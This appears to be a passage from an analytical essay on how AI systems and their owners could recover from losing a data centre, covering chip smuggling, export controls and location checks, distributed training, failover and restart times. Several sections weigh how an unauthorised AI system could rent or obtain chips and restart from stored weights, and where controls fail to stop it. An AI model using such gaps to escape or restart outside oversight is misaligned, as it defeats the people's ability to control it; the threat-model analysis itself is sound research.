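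Evidence about smuggling has since strengthened the sceptics' case. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had moved about 660,000 H100 equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central figure is about a third of China's total AI computing and would be enough for six systems of 5,000 machines. It excludes chips that Chinese customers rent abroad. Nearly 300,000 of the H100 equivalents come from public allegations, most of them not yet tested in court. The rest depends heavily on the share of smuggling that is detected, for which Epoch considered values from 10% to 80%. C4ADS (2026), which searched open records for diverted chips, thinks its findings almost certainly understate the true volume.

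These chips went to buyers with money, buildings and staff, in a country where reselling them is legal. The evidence therefore shows that a large state can get around other countries' controls and rebuild at cluster scale. It is much weaker evidence about an AI system without a government behind it. Such a system would need far fewer chips to restart, which would make them easier to get, but it would have to operate where the authorities wanted it shut down.

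The United States has responded by tightening its rules. On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department issued an interim rule to stop Chinese AI developers from renting restricted chips through data centres in other countries, as Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. A week later it added Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of diverting chips, and six other Southeast Asian companies to its Entity List of firms subject to export restrictions. The Chip Security Act would go further by requiring a way to track the location of advanced chips sent abroad or monitor inventories of them. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that congressional leaders agreed in early December to put the act in the annual defence bill, but Congress had not yet passed it. Nvidia and other companies had earlier argued that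 tracking was untested and might not be feasible. Nvidia has now announced that it will require smaller specialist cloud companies outside the United States to use its own location software.

One way to track a chip is to time its replies. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes how a trusted server at a known location sends a message to a chip, and the chip replies with proof of its identity. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds must be within 1,500 km of the server. Several servers in different places can narrow the area further.

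But a chip's location does not reveal who has rented it or what it is running. A chip in Malaysia that stays in its registered data centre would pass every check, even if an unauthorised system was using it. The November rule has a similar gap. In *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China*, Kasanmascheff describes licences for data centres that supply "significant computing power" to companies based in countries such as China. Such a rule is unlikely to cover someone renting five machines, and an AI system is not a company based in one of those countries. The new measures target states and their companies. They make it harder to rebuild a cluster but do little to prevent small rentals like those discussed in the 2024 exchange.

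Barnett would close some of that gap by limiting direct sales to small buyers and having them rent from large cloud companies, which are easier to monitor. He also wants location checks that owners cannot switch off. Both measures would apply mainly to new chips, which he considers much easier to track than chips already sold. Even then, millions of older chips would stay in use for years, and any with enough memory could run a stored copy.

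### Whether falling hardware needs change the answer

Another reply to the hardware view is that strong models will soon need so little hardware that nobody can deny it to them. Developers do keep finding ways to reach the same ability with less computing, and Barnett cites estimates that the amount needed for training falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. If a model takes 100,000 chips to train today, an equally capable one would take about 11,000 chips two years from now at the lower rate, or about 28 at the higher one. This range is so wide that it supports almost any forecast about who will be able to train such models by the end of the decade.

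Those estimates are about training, though, and restoring a backup involves no training. A file that occupies 1 TB today will still occupy 1 TB after ten years in a vault, and will need just as much chip memory to run. Better training methods may let someone train a smaller model that is equally capable, and a company would happily switch to it, since its customers want the service rather than a particular set of weights. But an equally capable successor does not help if the aim is for one particular model to survive.

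The number of chips needed to run an existing weights file can fall in two ways. Newer chips have more memory; the B200, for example, has more than the H200. Storing each weight less precisely also saves memory, but may make the answers worse. Developers may already be using much of that saving. The weights of the open model Kimi K3 average about 4.5 bits per parameter, whereas many earlier models used 16. Even so, its developer recommends 64 chips, more than five eight-chip machines provide. The largest open models have grown faster than the memory of a single machine, so restarting one now takes several dozen chips rather than a few.

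Methods that use more computing while a model is running also increase the value of hardware. Reasoning models give better answers if they can work on a problem for longer. Barnett notes that this could raise abilities to dangerous levels, but that if it takes enough computing, it may be possible only on large clusters that governments already monitor. A reasoning model restarted on 0.1% of the hardware would give fewer answers, and its answers to hard questions would be worse unless the user could wait.

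Efficiency gains are also available to everyone. If new methods allowed five machines to do what 5,000 do now, a rival with 5,000 machines could use the same methods to do a thousand times more. A company or state that wants to keep up with its competitors would still need its cluster back. The gains matter more to someone whose goal requires only a fixed level of ability, because the hardware for it eventually becomes easy to find. In the extreme case Barnett considers, a single consumer graphics card could train a catastrophically dangerous model, and controlling large clusters would no longer prevent anyone from training one.

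## The case that running copies can be spread out at little cost

An owner who fears losing a whole cluster can divide its chips among several sites in advance. On the third view, the usual objection, that distance would slow the running copies' joint work, applies only to tightly coupled work. If the copies mostly work separately and exchange occasional messages, the owner can spread them out and lose very little speed. The owner then has less need for stored copies, because other sites are already running when one fails.

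### How long a signal takes

Light travels through optical fibre at about 200,000 km a second, so a signal takes about 50 milliseconds (ms) to cross a 10,000 km link and about 100 ms for the round trip.

| Length of fibre | Shortest possible round trip |
|---|---|
| 100 m (within a building) | 0.001 ms |
| 83 km | 0.83 ms |
| 1,000 km | 10 ms |
| 10,000 km | 100 ms |
| 20,000 km (halfway round the world) | 200 ms |

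Real links can come close to these limits. Lagonsin (2026), in *WhiteFibre launches cross-data-centre AI supercluster*, reports that a commercial network links two data centres 83 km apart and presents them to customers as a single cluster. The round trip takes 0.9 ms, according to *Scaling AI Across Sites* (2026), a page from WEKA, which supplies the storage. Longer cables rarely follow the shortest route, so their delays are usually further above the minimum.

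An owner can increase bandwidth, the amount of data a link carries each second, by laying more fibre, but this does not make the signal arrive sooner. Even optical networks cannot eliminate the delay, according to Tom's Hardware's *Power and cooling limits push 100,000+ accelerator AI clusters*. Hollow fibre, which some financial traders use, carries light at close to its speed in a vacuum, but would only cut the 100 ms to about 67 ms.

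### Three kinds of work over 10,000 km

Splitting a single running copy across such a link would slow each answer badly. Suppose one site holds the first half of a model's layers and the other holds the second half. The model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and it needs each token before it can start on the next. Every token therefore takes at least one round trip between the sites, which limits each answer to 10 tokens a second. An answer of 10,000 tokens would take about 17 minutes. The chips can work on other answers while they wait, so their total output need not fall much.

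The delay is far worse if the two sites share the work inside every layer. They must then exchange results at least once per layer, and in a model with 80 layers the crossings alone take 4 seconds per token, so the same answer would take 11 hours. But an owner doesn't need to split a copy this way. In the system imagined earlier, each of the 4,000 running copies fits on one eight-chip machine, so the owner can keep every copy whole and spread the copies out.

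Copies at different sites may still need to agree on something before they continue. If each decision takes one round trip of 100 milliseconds and depends on the one before, the copies can make at most 10 decisions a second. But they can settle many items in each decision, so with 1,000 items per decision they could settle up to 10,000 items a second.

Agents, which are running copies that carry out long tasks by themselves, lose the least. If an agent works for a time *w* and then waits for a round trip of length *d*, it spends a share *d*/(*w* + *d*) of its time waiting. The table shows this share when *d* is 100 ms.

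| Work between messages | Share of time lost to waiting |
|---|---|
| 10 ms | 91% |
| 100 ms | 50% |
| 1 second | 9% |
| 10 seconds | 1% |
| 10 minutes | 0.02% |

For the imagined system, a 1% loss is equivalent to losing 40 of its 4,000 copies. An agent that works on something else while it waits for a reply loses even less.

Large numbers of AI agents have already coordinated by message. During a security incident in July 2026, about 1,200 of OpenAI's agents sent one another more than 70,000 messages and files, according to METR (2026), a research organisation that investigated the incident. That is about 58 per agent, so if each had delayed its sender by 100 ms, the total delay would have been less than 6 seconds per agent. The agents may all have been running in one place, so the incident is not evidence of coordination over long distances.

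The calculation also assumes that messages are short. A message of 100 kilobytes, about the length of a long report, takes less than a millisecond to send at 1 gigabit per second. If future agents exchanged large parts of their internal working memory instead of text, each message might be 10 gigabytes and take 80 seconds to send at the same speed. The agents would then need much faster links or would have to be close together.

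### How distant sites agree

Some decisions cannot have two answers. If copies at several sites spend money from the same account, they need a single record of what they have spent. One common way to keep such a record is majority agreement, which works roughly like this with five sites:

1. One site proposes an entry, such as a payment, and sends it to the other four.
2. Each site that receives the proposal checks that it has not accepted a conflicting one, writes the entry to its own disk and replies.
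3. Once three of the five sites have accepted the entry, counting the proposer, it is final.
4. The proposer tells the other sites. Any site that was out of action copies the missing entries when it returns.

Two contradictory entries cannot both become final, because any two groups of three sites share at least one site, and that site will not accept both. Two competing proposals could still split the votes so that neither gets three, so the sites normally elect one site to make all the proposals.

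Five sites can keep making decisions after losing any two of them, and three sites after losing any one. With five sites, the proposer needs only two replies besides its own vote, so it does not have to wait for the two farthest sites. If two of the other sites are within 1,000 km of it, a decision takes about 10 ms, even if the remaining two are on other continents. But placing three sites this close together for speed makes them more likely to fail together, and the two remaining sites would not have a majority.

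Suppose a broken cable cuts off two of five sites from the other three. The three are still a majority, so they keep operating. The two have no way to detect whether the others are destroyed or just unreachable. If the two wait, they can make no shared decisions until someone repairs the cable or, if the other three sites have burned down, until the owner steps in. If they act alone, both groups may spend the same money. A cleverer procedure would not remove this choice, because the two sites cannot get the information they need while the cable is broken.

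Under the CAP theorem, a system divided by a broken link (a partition) cannot guarantee both consistency (every site has the same record) and availability (every site keeps working). *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026), a paper from Google DeepMind and Google Research, applies similar reasoning to AI training. Standard training puts consistency first, so one failed chip can stop thousands of others. The Google team argues that large training runs should instead keep going and tolerate some disagreement among sites.

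Disagreement between copies does little harm in much of the work that agents do. If two groups of copies lose contact and investigate the same question, they waste some effort but can compare results later. They need agreement from a majority of copies only for actions that they cannot repeat or undo, such as payments. A broken link would then stop only a small part of the system's work.

### A training run over 23 sites

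Training is the hardest test of this view because the machines involved normally exchange data at every step. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* sets out a design for a 10-gigawatt training run spread over 23 sites in the eastern United States. Each site would be near an existing gas power plant with 300 to 800 megawatts of spare capacity, and a 4,800 km ring of fibre would connect them. Together, the sites would have about 3.7 million GPUs, enough to do 100 times as much computing in 100 days as the largest training run at the time of the study.

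Every site in the design has a full copy of the model and processes its own share of each batch of training data. It then calculates the gradient, a set of numbers that describes how the weights should change. The sites pass their gradients around the ring, add them up and make the same change to every copy before starting the next batch. Google trained its Gemini 2.5 model this way across several buildings, which Epoch AI thinks were close together. Nvidia has tested a similar method between two data centres 1,000 km apart.

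The design works if this exchange takes much less time than the computing. Epoch AI assumes a model with 72 trillion parameters and about 1.8 million batches, which leaves 4.8 seconds per batch in a 100-day run. It sets a limit of 250 ms for the exchange, about 5% of that time.

| Part of the design | Epoch AI's estimate |
|---|---|
| Signal delay around the ring | 24 ms |
| Time to send the gradient | about 190 ms |
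| Whole exchange | about 220 ms |
| Bandwidth between neighbouring sites | 6 petabits per second |
| Cost of laying the fibre | $290 million |
| Cost of the switches | $120 million |
| Cost of building the data centres | about $90 billion |

At worst, the run would take five days longer than on a single campus. The real delay should be smaller, because the sites can start sending parts of the gradient before they finish calculating the rest. The network would cost $410 million, less than 1% of the cost of the buildings, and the chips would cost about another $150 billion.

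Distance accounts for about a tenth of the exchange time. Most of the time is due to the amount of data, which is why the design needs links with 30 times the capacity of MAREA, a large transatlantic cable. Doubling the length of the ring would raise the signal delay to 48 ms and add about $290 million in fibre costs, but the whole exchange would still take less than 250 ms. An owner who can afford such a network could therefore spread even the most tightly coupled part of AI development across a continent.

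Epoch AI wrote the study to find out whether a power shortage would limit AI, and does not claim that the network would survive an attack. The design would in some ways make the run more fragile, because every site has to finish a batch before any site can start the next. If each site independently had a 1% chance of an interruption on a given day, the chance that at least one of the 23 sites would be interrupted that day is 1 − 0.99²³, or about 21%. The links between sites can also fail. A ring still connects every site after one break, since data can go the other way round, but two breaks divide it. Because all the sites are in one country, a single government could also order them all to stop.

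Epoch AI lists other drawbacks. Scheduling the work and saving progress become more complicated, and the builder has to find skilled workers in many places and get permits from many authorities. A single campus can also run any training method that works across distant sites, but a new method might need more communication than distant sites can manage. Epoch AI expects companies to prefer single campuses as long as they can get enough power, and to connect distant sites mainly when a project needs more than about 10 gigawatts. Any protection against losing a site would be a side benefit of spreading out for electricity.

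### Training with fewer exchanges

Sites can avoid such expensive links by exchanging data less often. In a method called DiLoCo (Distributed Low-Communication), each site trains its own copy of the model for many steps without contacting the others. The sites then combine their changes to the weights and start the next round from the same updated weights. Exchanging data every 500 steps instead of every step cuts the bandwidth they need to one five-hundredth. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) reports that DiLoCo's developers found only a slight loss in model quality.

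In the original DiLoCo, every site has to wait for the slowest at the end of each round. Google's newer version, Decoupled DiLoCo, removes the wait. A central program collects whatever changes are ready, combines them and sends the result back while each site carries on training. The program can go ahead after receiving changes from a single site and doesn't need a majority. Training can tolerate this because, unlike conflicting payments, slightly different sets of weights can be averaged.

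Even so, ignoring the slower sites can make the model worse. The Google team tested this with eight groups of chips that ran at different speeds. When the program waited for all eight groups, the model averaged 37.6% on tests with images, but the chips did useful work only 84% of the time. When it waited for only one group, the chips were never idle, but the average fell to 25.7%. Adding a short grace period, so that more groups could contribute to each update, raised the average to 37.0% without leaving any chips idle.

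*Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) reports using the method of that name to train a model with 12 billion parameters across four regions of the United States. The regions were connected at 2 to 5 gigabits per second, about a millionth of the bandwidth in Epoch AI's design, although the model was also thousands of times smaller. Training was more than 20 times faster than with conventional methods. In a comparison of model quality, Decoupled DiLoCo averaged 64.1% on a set of benchmarks, compared with 64.4% for standard training. The paper reports similar quality for the two methods at sizes up to 9 billion parameters.

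Decoupled DiLoCo also copes much better with failures. The team simulated 1.2 million chips that each failed about once a year, so one failed about every 26 seconds. With the chips in eight independent groups, the system spent 88% of its time on useful training, compared with 58% for a standard method that can drop failed machines and carry on with fewer. Training never stopped completely, and in other tests it continued after entire groups were lost. Those groups rejoined once they were working again. However, the failures were simulated, and the real experiments used thousands of chips, not millions. The groups also depend on the central program to keep their copies from diverging, so an owner would have to protect that program too.

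The largest of the 2026 runs by number of parameters used ordinary internet connections. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes a model with 72 billion parameters, trained on about 1.1 trillion tokens by a changing group of participants who earned rewards for the computing they contributed. Up to 20 took part at a time, each with at least eight B200 chips. They alternated 20 minutes of computing with about 70 seconds of compressing and exchanging their changes to the model, so the chips were computing about 94.5% of the time. Even between opposite sides of the world, a signal's round trip would take only a fraction of a second. The rest of the 70-second pause went on preparing the data and sending it over slow connections.

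The quality of Covenant-72B is harder to judge. It scored 67.1% on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, slightly above the 65.6% of Meta's older LLaMA-2-70B, which was trained in a conventional cluster on nearly twice as much text. On HellaSwag, a test of common sense, it scored 80.6% against LLaMA-2-70B's 84.3%. Lidin and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is not fully controlled, because the models learned from different data. The scores show that training over the internet can produce a working model of this size, but they don't establish how much quality is lost by training this way.

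*Agora* (2026), from the company Pluralis Research, describes a 40-day run over 500 billion tokens in which no participant had a complete copy of the weights. Each of 330 machines, most with consumer graphics cards, held one stage of an 8.6-billion-parameter model and passed its results to the machines with the next stage. Participants can join with much smaller machines this way, but if every machine with a particular stage disappeared and nobody had saved that stage elsewhere, the remaining machines could not run the model. In the Covenant-72B run, by contrast, any one participant had all the weights.

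### How far these results extend

All these models are small by the standards of leading companies. At the end of 2025, Epoch AI put the largest training runs over the internet at about a thousandth of the computing used for the leading models. Covenant-72B took about 5 × 10²³ operations, by the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token, which is within the range Epoch AI gave for earlier internet runs. Epoch AI believes much larger runs are technically feasible, but doubts that the groups training over the internet will assemble enough chips to catch up this decade. Large companies can afford more efficient data centres, so they have little reason to train this way.

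The loss of quality may also grow with the number of sites. Epoch AI cites earlier experiments with DiLoCo in which going from one site to eight lowered quality as much as using 1.5 times less computing would. If that pattern continued, matching the quality of one site would take about 1.8 times as much computing with 23 sites and about six times as much with 10,000. This seems to conflict with Google's finding that eight groups match standard training. Decoupled DiLoCo may combine the changes better, or the benchmarks may be too coarse to pick up the difference. Either way, a handful of large sites looks much more practical than thousands of small ones.

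Another difficulty is that many of the largest models are mixtures of experts, in which each token passes through only a few of many specialised parts. *FoMoE* (2026) explains that the experts are usually kept together on fast links because each token's data has to reach the right ones during training. *Democratizing LLM Training with the Edge* (2026), whose experiments stop at 1 billion parameters, warns that naively dividing the experts among distant sites can increase communication and overload some sites. An owner can avoid this by keeping every expert at every site, as in Google's tests, but each site then needs enough memory for the whole model. *FoMoE* proposes a way to remove that requirement and reports no loss of performance.

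*Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (2026) further relaxes the need for agreement between sites by keeping their weights close without ever making them identical. The models improved about as fast as DiLoCo's, and the method tolerated communication failures better.

Some kinds of training don't require machines to coordinate closely. In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at a problem and learns from the ones that succeed. Machines can generate these attempts with weights that are a few updates old, so they don't need to receive every update immediately. The company Prime Intellect used more than 800 machines to train a 32-billion-parameter model this way, according to Epoch AI. As developers devote a larger share of their computing to such methods, the distance between machines matters less.

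An owner who only wants an existing model to keep working does not need to train. For that owner, the agent calculation matters more than any of the training results, and it depends on how long the copies can work between messages. The training results matter to a company or state that must also keep up with its rivals after losing a site.

### What small sites waste

Every site with a running copy needs enough chips to hold the whole model. This makes spare copies expensive, but an owner who needs all 4,000 copies anyway can spread them out without buying more chips, because 20 sites with 200 copies each need 32,000 chips in total, the same as one site with 4,000 copies.

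Small sites can also leave chips underused. A machine has to read the model's weights from memory to write a token, but the same read can produce a token for each of many requests. A machine with eight chips reads about 64 TB a second, based on Epoch AI's figure for the memory speed of this generation, so it takes about 16 ms to read a 1 TB model. It can therefore write about 64 tokens a second for one customer, or about 2,000 in total for 32, for the same rent. The gain from serving requests together is smaller for a mixture-of-experts model until there are enough requests to keep all the experts busy.

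Small sites have a harder time keeping their machines evenly busy because demand varies proportionally more when there are fewer customers. If customers arrive independently and a site handles an average of *N* requests at once, that number typically varies by about √*N*. To cover twice that variation, the owner needs spare capacity equal to 2/√*N* of the site's average load. The table applies this formula to the imagined system, whose 4,000 copies each handle an average of 32 requests at once.

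| Number of sites | Chips at each site | Spare capacity for busy moments | Share of the system lost if one site fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32,000 | 0.6% | 100% |
| 20 | 1,600 | 2.5% | 5% |
| 100 | 320 | 5.6% | 1% |
| 4,000 | 8 | 35% | 0.025% |

Going from one site to 20 cuts the loss from a single site failure to 5% of the system and needs only about 2% more capacity. Going from 100 sites to 4,000 adds about 30 percentage points to the spare capacity and reduces that loss by less than 1% of the system. Epoch AI similarly sees little advantage in very small data centres.

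The table assumes that each site serves only its own customers, but a busy site could pass requests to a quieter one. Online AI services often take seconds to start answering, according to Epoch AI, so few customers would notice an extra 100 ms. With good routing, 100 sites could share most of their spare capacity and be nearly as efficient as one. But the owner would then depend on the routing system and would need to run it from more than one site.

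### Power, upkeep and shared faults

Each extra site needs a power connection, cooling, guards and technicians, and some of these costs are much the same for 300 chips as for 30,000. The owner also has to manage all the sites as one system. *ScaleAcross* (2026), a study of networks for training in several data centres, lists tasks such as keeping the sites connected, moving work between them and applying the same rules at each. Whether the extra expense is worthwhile depends on how often sites fail and how long a replacement would take to start.

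Power, however, can be easier to find in small amounts. At the rate used earlier for the 5,000-machine system, the imagined system would need roughly 80 to 100 megawatts including cooling, or about 4 to 5 megawatts at each of 20 sites. Epoch AI notes that requests to connect 200 megawatts or more to the American grid take over 55 months to process, and that electricity companies may prefer several smaller customers to one very large one. For a much bigger system, the time saved in getting power could outweigh the cost of running more sites.

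These options are mostly open to companies and states. The internet training runs are a closer comparison for an AI system acting without authorisation, because they used ordinary connections. But they relied on willing participants who contributed their own chips.

Distance also doesn't protect against a fault that all the running copies share. If the owner sends a faulty update to 20 sites, all 20 may stop working within minutes, and the fast links that let them work as one system also help the fault spread. A stored copy that is disconnected from the network doesn't receive the update, so the owner can use it to restore the previous version at every site. Spreading the running copies also increases the risk of theft, because the weights are on machines at all 20 sites and thieves could steal them from any one.

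## The case that everything depends on how fast the system restarts

If a faulty update stops all 20 of an owner's sites, the owner is in much the same position as someone whose only cluster has burned down. In both cases, nothing is running, intact copies of the weights exist elsewhere, and the damage depends on how long the system stays off. A system that fails once in a year loses about 0.01% of that year's output if it restarts within an hour, and about 16% if the restart takes two months.

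On the fourth view, stored copies therefore turn the choice between spreading out and staying together into a choice of recovery time. An owner can keep all running copies in one cluster and accept a long outage after a disaster, or pay to run copies in several places and have almost no outage. Many other arrangements fall between these two, each with its own cost.

### Recovery time and three kinds of standby

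Planners face the same choice with ordinary computer systems. In its *Contingency Planning Guide for Federal Information Systems*, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) advises agencies to first determine the longest acceptable interruption to each of their tasks. The recovery time objective, which is the target for restoring the computers, must normally be shorter, because staff still have to reprocess data afterward. A separate target, the recovery point objective, limits how much recent data the agency can lose.

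NIST advises agencies to look for the point where the cost of long interruptions balances the cost of the backups that prevent them, which differs for every organisation. It ranks alternate sites by how much is already in place. A cold site has space, power, cooling and network connections but no computers. A warm site has some of the equipment, and a hot site has all of it, plus staff. A mirrored site is identical to the main one and receives its data in real time, which gives virtually 100% availability at the highest price.

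A weights file in a vault provides less than any of these, since even a cold site has a building with electricity. For an AI system, classifying backups by what is already running is more useful. Cold standby is only a stored copy. Warm standby is a few copies running at another site. Active standby is several sites already sharing the full workload, with enough spare capacity to cover the loss of one. The table applies these definitions to the imagined system of 4,000 copies, which costs about $290 million a month at the B200 rate.

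| Standby | Example | Extra cost per month | Capacity just after losing the main site (or one of the 11) | Chips still needed for full capacity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cold | 20 stored copies | $370 | 0% | 32,000 |
| Warm | 40 copies running elsewhere | $2.9 million | 1% | 31,680 |
| Active | 11 sites, each able to do a tenth of the work | $29 million | 100% | 0 |

Warm standby costs nearly 8,000 times as much as cold standby and hardly shortens the wait for full capacity. But it lets the owner answer the most urgent requests in the meantime, and it shows every day that the file works. To restore the other 99% of capacity quickly, the owner would have to reserve a second set of chips, which would double the bill.

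Sharing a reserve with other customers is cheaper but less reliable. NIST warns that several organisations may contract for the same alternate site, which cannot hold them all if one disaster hits too many of them. AI companies that all planned to rent the same spare cluster would have the same problem.

NIST's guidance is also written for shorter outages than the destruction of an AI cluster would cause. US agencies must be able to resume essential functions within 12 hours and keep them going at an alternate site for up to 30 days. An AI company that has to rebuild a data centre would need its alternate site for a year or more.

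### Five stages of a restart

Recovery time is the sum of five stages: noticing the loss, deciding to restart, obtaining hardware, loading the file and resuming work.

An owner usually notices within minutes that a site has gone offline, but may take much longer to find out why. In March 2026, Amazon first reported that "objects" had struck its data centres in the Emirates. According to The Stack, Amazon took nearly 36 hours from its first report of disruption to say that two facilities had been "directly struck". Amazon's engineers may have known sooner, but customers deciding whether to move had to rely on what the company told them.

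Someone then has to decide whether to restart the system, and NIST gives the final authority to a senior manager, such as a chief information officer, who also sets spending and the acceptable level of risk. Restarting the imagined system commits its owner to spending $290 million a month, so few companies would leave the decision to a junior engineer or an automatic rule.

Getting hardware can take days if a supplier has free chips, or several years if it requires a new data centre. NIST describes three ways to prepare: agreements that give the owner priority with suppliers, spare equipment bought in advance, and arrangements to use compatible equipment already running elsewhere. It adds that a widespread disaster may delay deliveries to everyone.

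Loading a 1 TB file onto the new cluster's 4,000 machines would take about 20 minutes over a 100-gigabit-per-second connection. The file reaches the cluster in 80 seconds. If the machines then pass it on at the same speed, doubling the number of copies each round, they all have it after 12 rounds, or 16 minutes. Each machine then reads the file from its disks into chip memory, which takes 100 seconds if the disks supply 10 gigabytes a second. If the connection to the cluster runs at 1 gigabit per second but the machines still share the file at 100, the total is about two and a half hours. If the backup is on a disk in a vault, someone also has to transport it to the new cluster, and NIST reminds planners to check the storage facility's opening hours.

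Once the model can produce output, staff still have to test it, reconnect it to data and customers, and repeat work that the failure interrupted. The table adds up the restart stages for two owners. The loading time comes from the calculation above, and the other figures are illustrative.

| Stage | Owner who must find 32,000 chips | Owner with 32,000 idle chips waiting |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing the loss | 1 hour | 10 minutes |
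| Deciding to restart | 1 day | 20 minutes |
| Obtaining hardware | 60 days | none |
| Loading the file | 20 minutes | 20 minutes |
| Resuming work | 7 days | 1 hour |
| Total | about 68 days | just under 2 hours |

For the owner without chips, loading accounts for about 0.02% of the delay, so a faster connection would make no practical difference. Loading speed matters only to an owner who has already paid to have chips available. An owner who wants the system running again within a minute of a failure has to keep the weights in chip memory beforehand, because loading the file afterward would take too long, and that means paying for running copies.

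### False alarms and rival restarts

When messages from the main site stop, a standby site can't detect whether the main site has burned down or a cable has broken. Messages can also stop while the network is working. Hazelcast's *Network Partitioning*, a documentation page for software that runs across many machines, explains that a program that pauses for long enough looks to the other programs as if it had crashed.

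The standby site can wait to see whether the messages resume, but each hour of waiting adds to the recovery time. Suppose a disaster destroys the main site once in 20 years on average, and short breaks in communication are much more common than long ones. The table shows what happens if the standby restarts automatically after a fixed period of silence. The frequencies are again illustrative.

| Silence before the standby restarts | Breaks this long in 20 years | Real disasters in 20 years | Share of restarts that are false alarms |
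|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 200 | 1 | 99.5% |
| 1 hour | 20 | 1 | 95% |
| 1 day | 1 | 1 | 50% |
| 1 week | 0.1 | 1 | 9% |

An owner with only stored copies can wait a week to find out whether an alarm is real, because a week adds little to a recovery that will take months anyway. The owner of an active standby is paying for a takeover within a minute, but almost every alarm acted on that quickly is false. Telephoning the site or looking at a photograph of it can show whether the alarm is real sooner than waiting would, and observers who use separate cables are less likely to be misled together.

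If the standby starts while the main site is still working, both act as the system in charge, a problem engineers call split-brain. This happened at GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code, on 21 October 2018. Maintenance work cut the connection between data centres on the east and west coasts of the United States for 43 seconds, according to a summary of the *October 21 post-incident analysis*. Software then put the west coast site in charge of several databases. By then, each coast had recorded some changes that the other lacked.

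GitHub's *October 21 post-incident analysis* (2018) reports that service was degraded for 24 hours and 11 minutes after the break, about 2,000 times as long as the break itself. GitHub ultimately lost no user data, but nine days later its staff were still reconciling a few seconds of database changes by hand. The standby had restarted quickly, and almost all of the recovery time was spent undoing the consequences of that restart.

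*The Network is Reliable* (2014), an informal survey of real network failures by Bailis and Kingsbury, describes a worse case. During a 90-second network break, paired file servers each marked the other as dead and sent it a command to shut down. The break delayed the commands, and some pairs registered both servers as active. When the network recovered, the commands arrived and both servers in a pair shut down, which made their files unavailable.

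Rival leaders can also appear without a broken cable. GitHub (2020) reports that in October 2020 its engineers were replacing machines in a cluster that coordinates other systems and added the new ones too quickly. The new machines elected a second leader, in effect creating a second cluster. The incident disrupted several services for about two and a half hours.

Owners can prevent rival restarts by giving the main site a permit that soon expires. Suppose the permit lasts 30 seconds and the main site must keep renewing it with a majority of the sites. If a broken cable prevents renewal, the main site stops when the permit runs out. The standby waits slightly longer than 30 seconds, to allow for differences between clocks, and then takes over, so two sites are never in charge at once. However, every takeover includes a short gap, and a healthy main site has to stop working whenever it loses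 contact with the majority.

Loading a stored copy by hand after a false alarm can cause the same trouble more slowly. The restored system lacks the latest records of the one still running, so both might pay the same bill or promise the same chips to different customers. Their identical weights may make them likely to reason alike, but the weights don't record what either system has just done.

### When one cluster beats ten sites

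A simple model shows how long a recovery can take before the owner would have done better to spread out. All its inputs are illustrative. An attack comes halfway through a 365-day year. One owner has a single cluster with stored copies elsewhere, loses the whole cluster and needs *T* days to return to full strength. If the cluster is back before the year ends, it produces

365 − *T*

days' worth of output.

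Another owner has the same number of chips, divided equally among ten sites. Distance slows their joint work, so together they produce only a share *e* of what a single cluster would. The attack destroys one site for good. The sites work at efficiency *e* for half the year and at 0.9*e* for the other half, an average of 0.95*e*, so they produce

0.95*e* × 365

days' worth. The single cluster wins if *T* is less than 365 × (1 − 0.95*e*). With *e* at 0.7, the limit is about 122 days. With *e* at 0.9, it is about 53 days.

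The model is biased against the ten sites, because in it the cluster's owner rebuilds but the owner of the ten sites never replaces the lost one. If that owner also replaces the site after *T* days, the ten sites produce *e* × (365 − 0.1*T*), and the limit falls. The limit rises if the attack is uncertain, because distance slows the ten sites every day, while the single cluster loses output only if the attack happens. The table compares all three versions. "No limit" means that the single cluster does better even if it stays out of action for the rest of the year.

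| Efficiency of the ten sites | Attack certain, lost site never replaced | Attack certain, lost site replaced after *T* days | 10% chance of attack, lost site never replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | no limit | no limit | no limit |
| 0.7 | 122 days | 118 days | no limit |
| 0.9 | 53 days | 40 days | no limit |
| 0.99 | 22 days | 4 days | 55 days |

The result depends heavily on the kind of work. Agents that work for 10 seconds between messages lose only about 1% of their time to a 100 ms delay. At that efficiency, an owner who expects an attack should spread out unless a lost cluster can be restored within three weeks, or within four days if small sites can also be replaced. Few owners could replace 32,000 chips that fast. If the work is so tightly coupled that distance reduces output by 30%, a single cluster is the better choice as long as it can be restored within about four months.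 That might be enough time to rent chips elsewhere but not to build a new data centre.

When attacks are unlikely, a small loss of efficiency reduces expected output more than a long recovery does. At a 10% annual risk of attack, spreading out increases the year's expected output only if *e* is above about 0.95, even if a lost cluster stays down for the rest of the year. Loosely coupled work can meet that condition, but tightly coupled work may not.

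The modeled attack also destroys only one of the ten sites. If it destroyed five, the limit at an efficiency of 0.9 would rise from 53 days to 119, because spreading out would have protected much less. The model leaves out the cost of running extra sites and any work lost with the main cluster. It also values each day's output equally, but a company whose customers leave in the second week gains little from a full recovery in the tenth, so its limit would be much lower than the one in the table.

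Recovery is usually more gradual than in the model. A cluster that recovers steadily from zero to full output over 100 days loses about 50 days of output, so 50 is the number to compare with the limit. Counting all 100 days as lost would make stored copies look worse than they are.

### The fire in Daejeon

South Korea's government data centre had this gradual kind of recovery after a lithium-ion battery caught fire on its fifth floor on 26 September 2025. The Korean newspaper Segye Ilbo's *국정자원 행정시스템 709개 모두 복구* ("All 709 systems restored") reports that workers had been moving batteries without properly cutting the power. Police referred 19 people to prosecutors, including the head of the agency that ran the site.

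Most of the systems that stopped had not burned. The fire destroyed 96, but it also disabled the temperature and humidity controls. Sakshi Post's *South Korea: 157 online govt services restored after data centre fire* reports that officials therefore shut down 647 systems to protect them from overheating. Even undamaged machines on other floors went offline because they depended on the same building.

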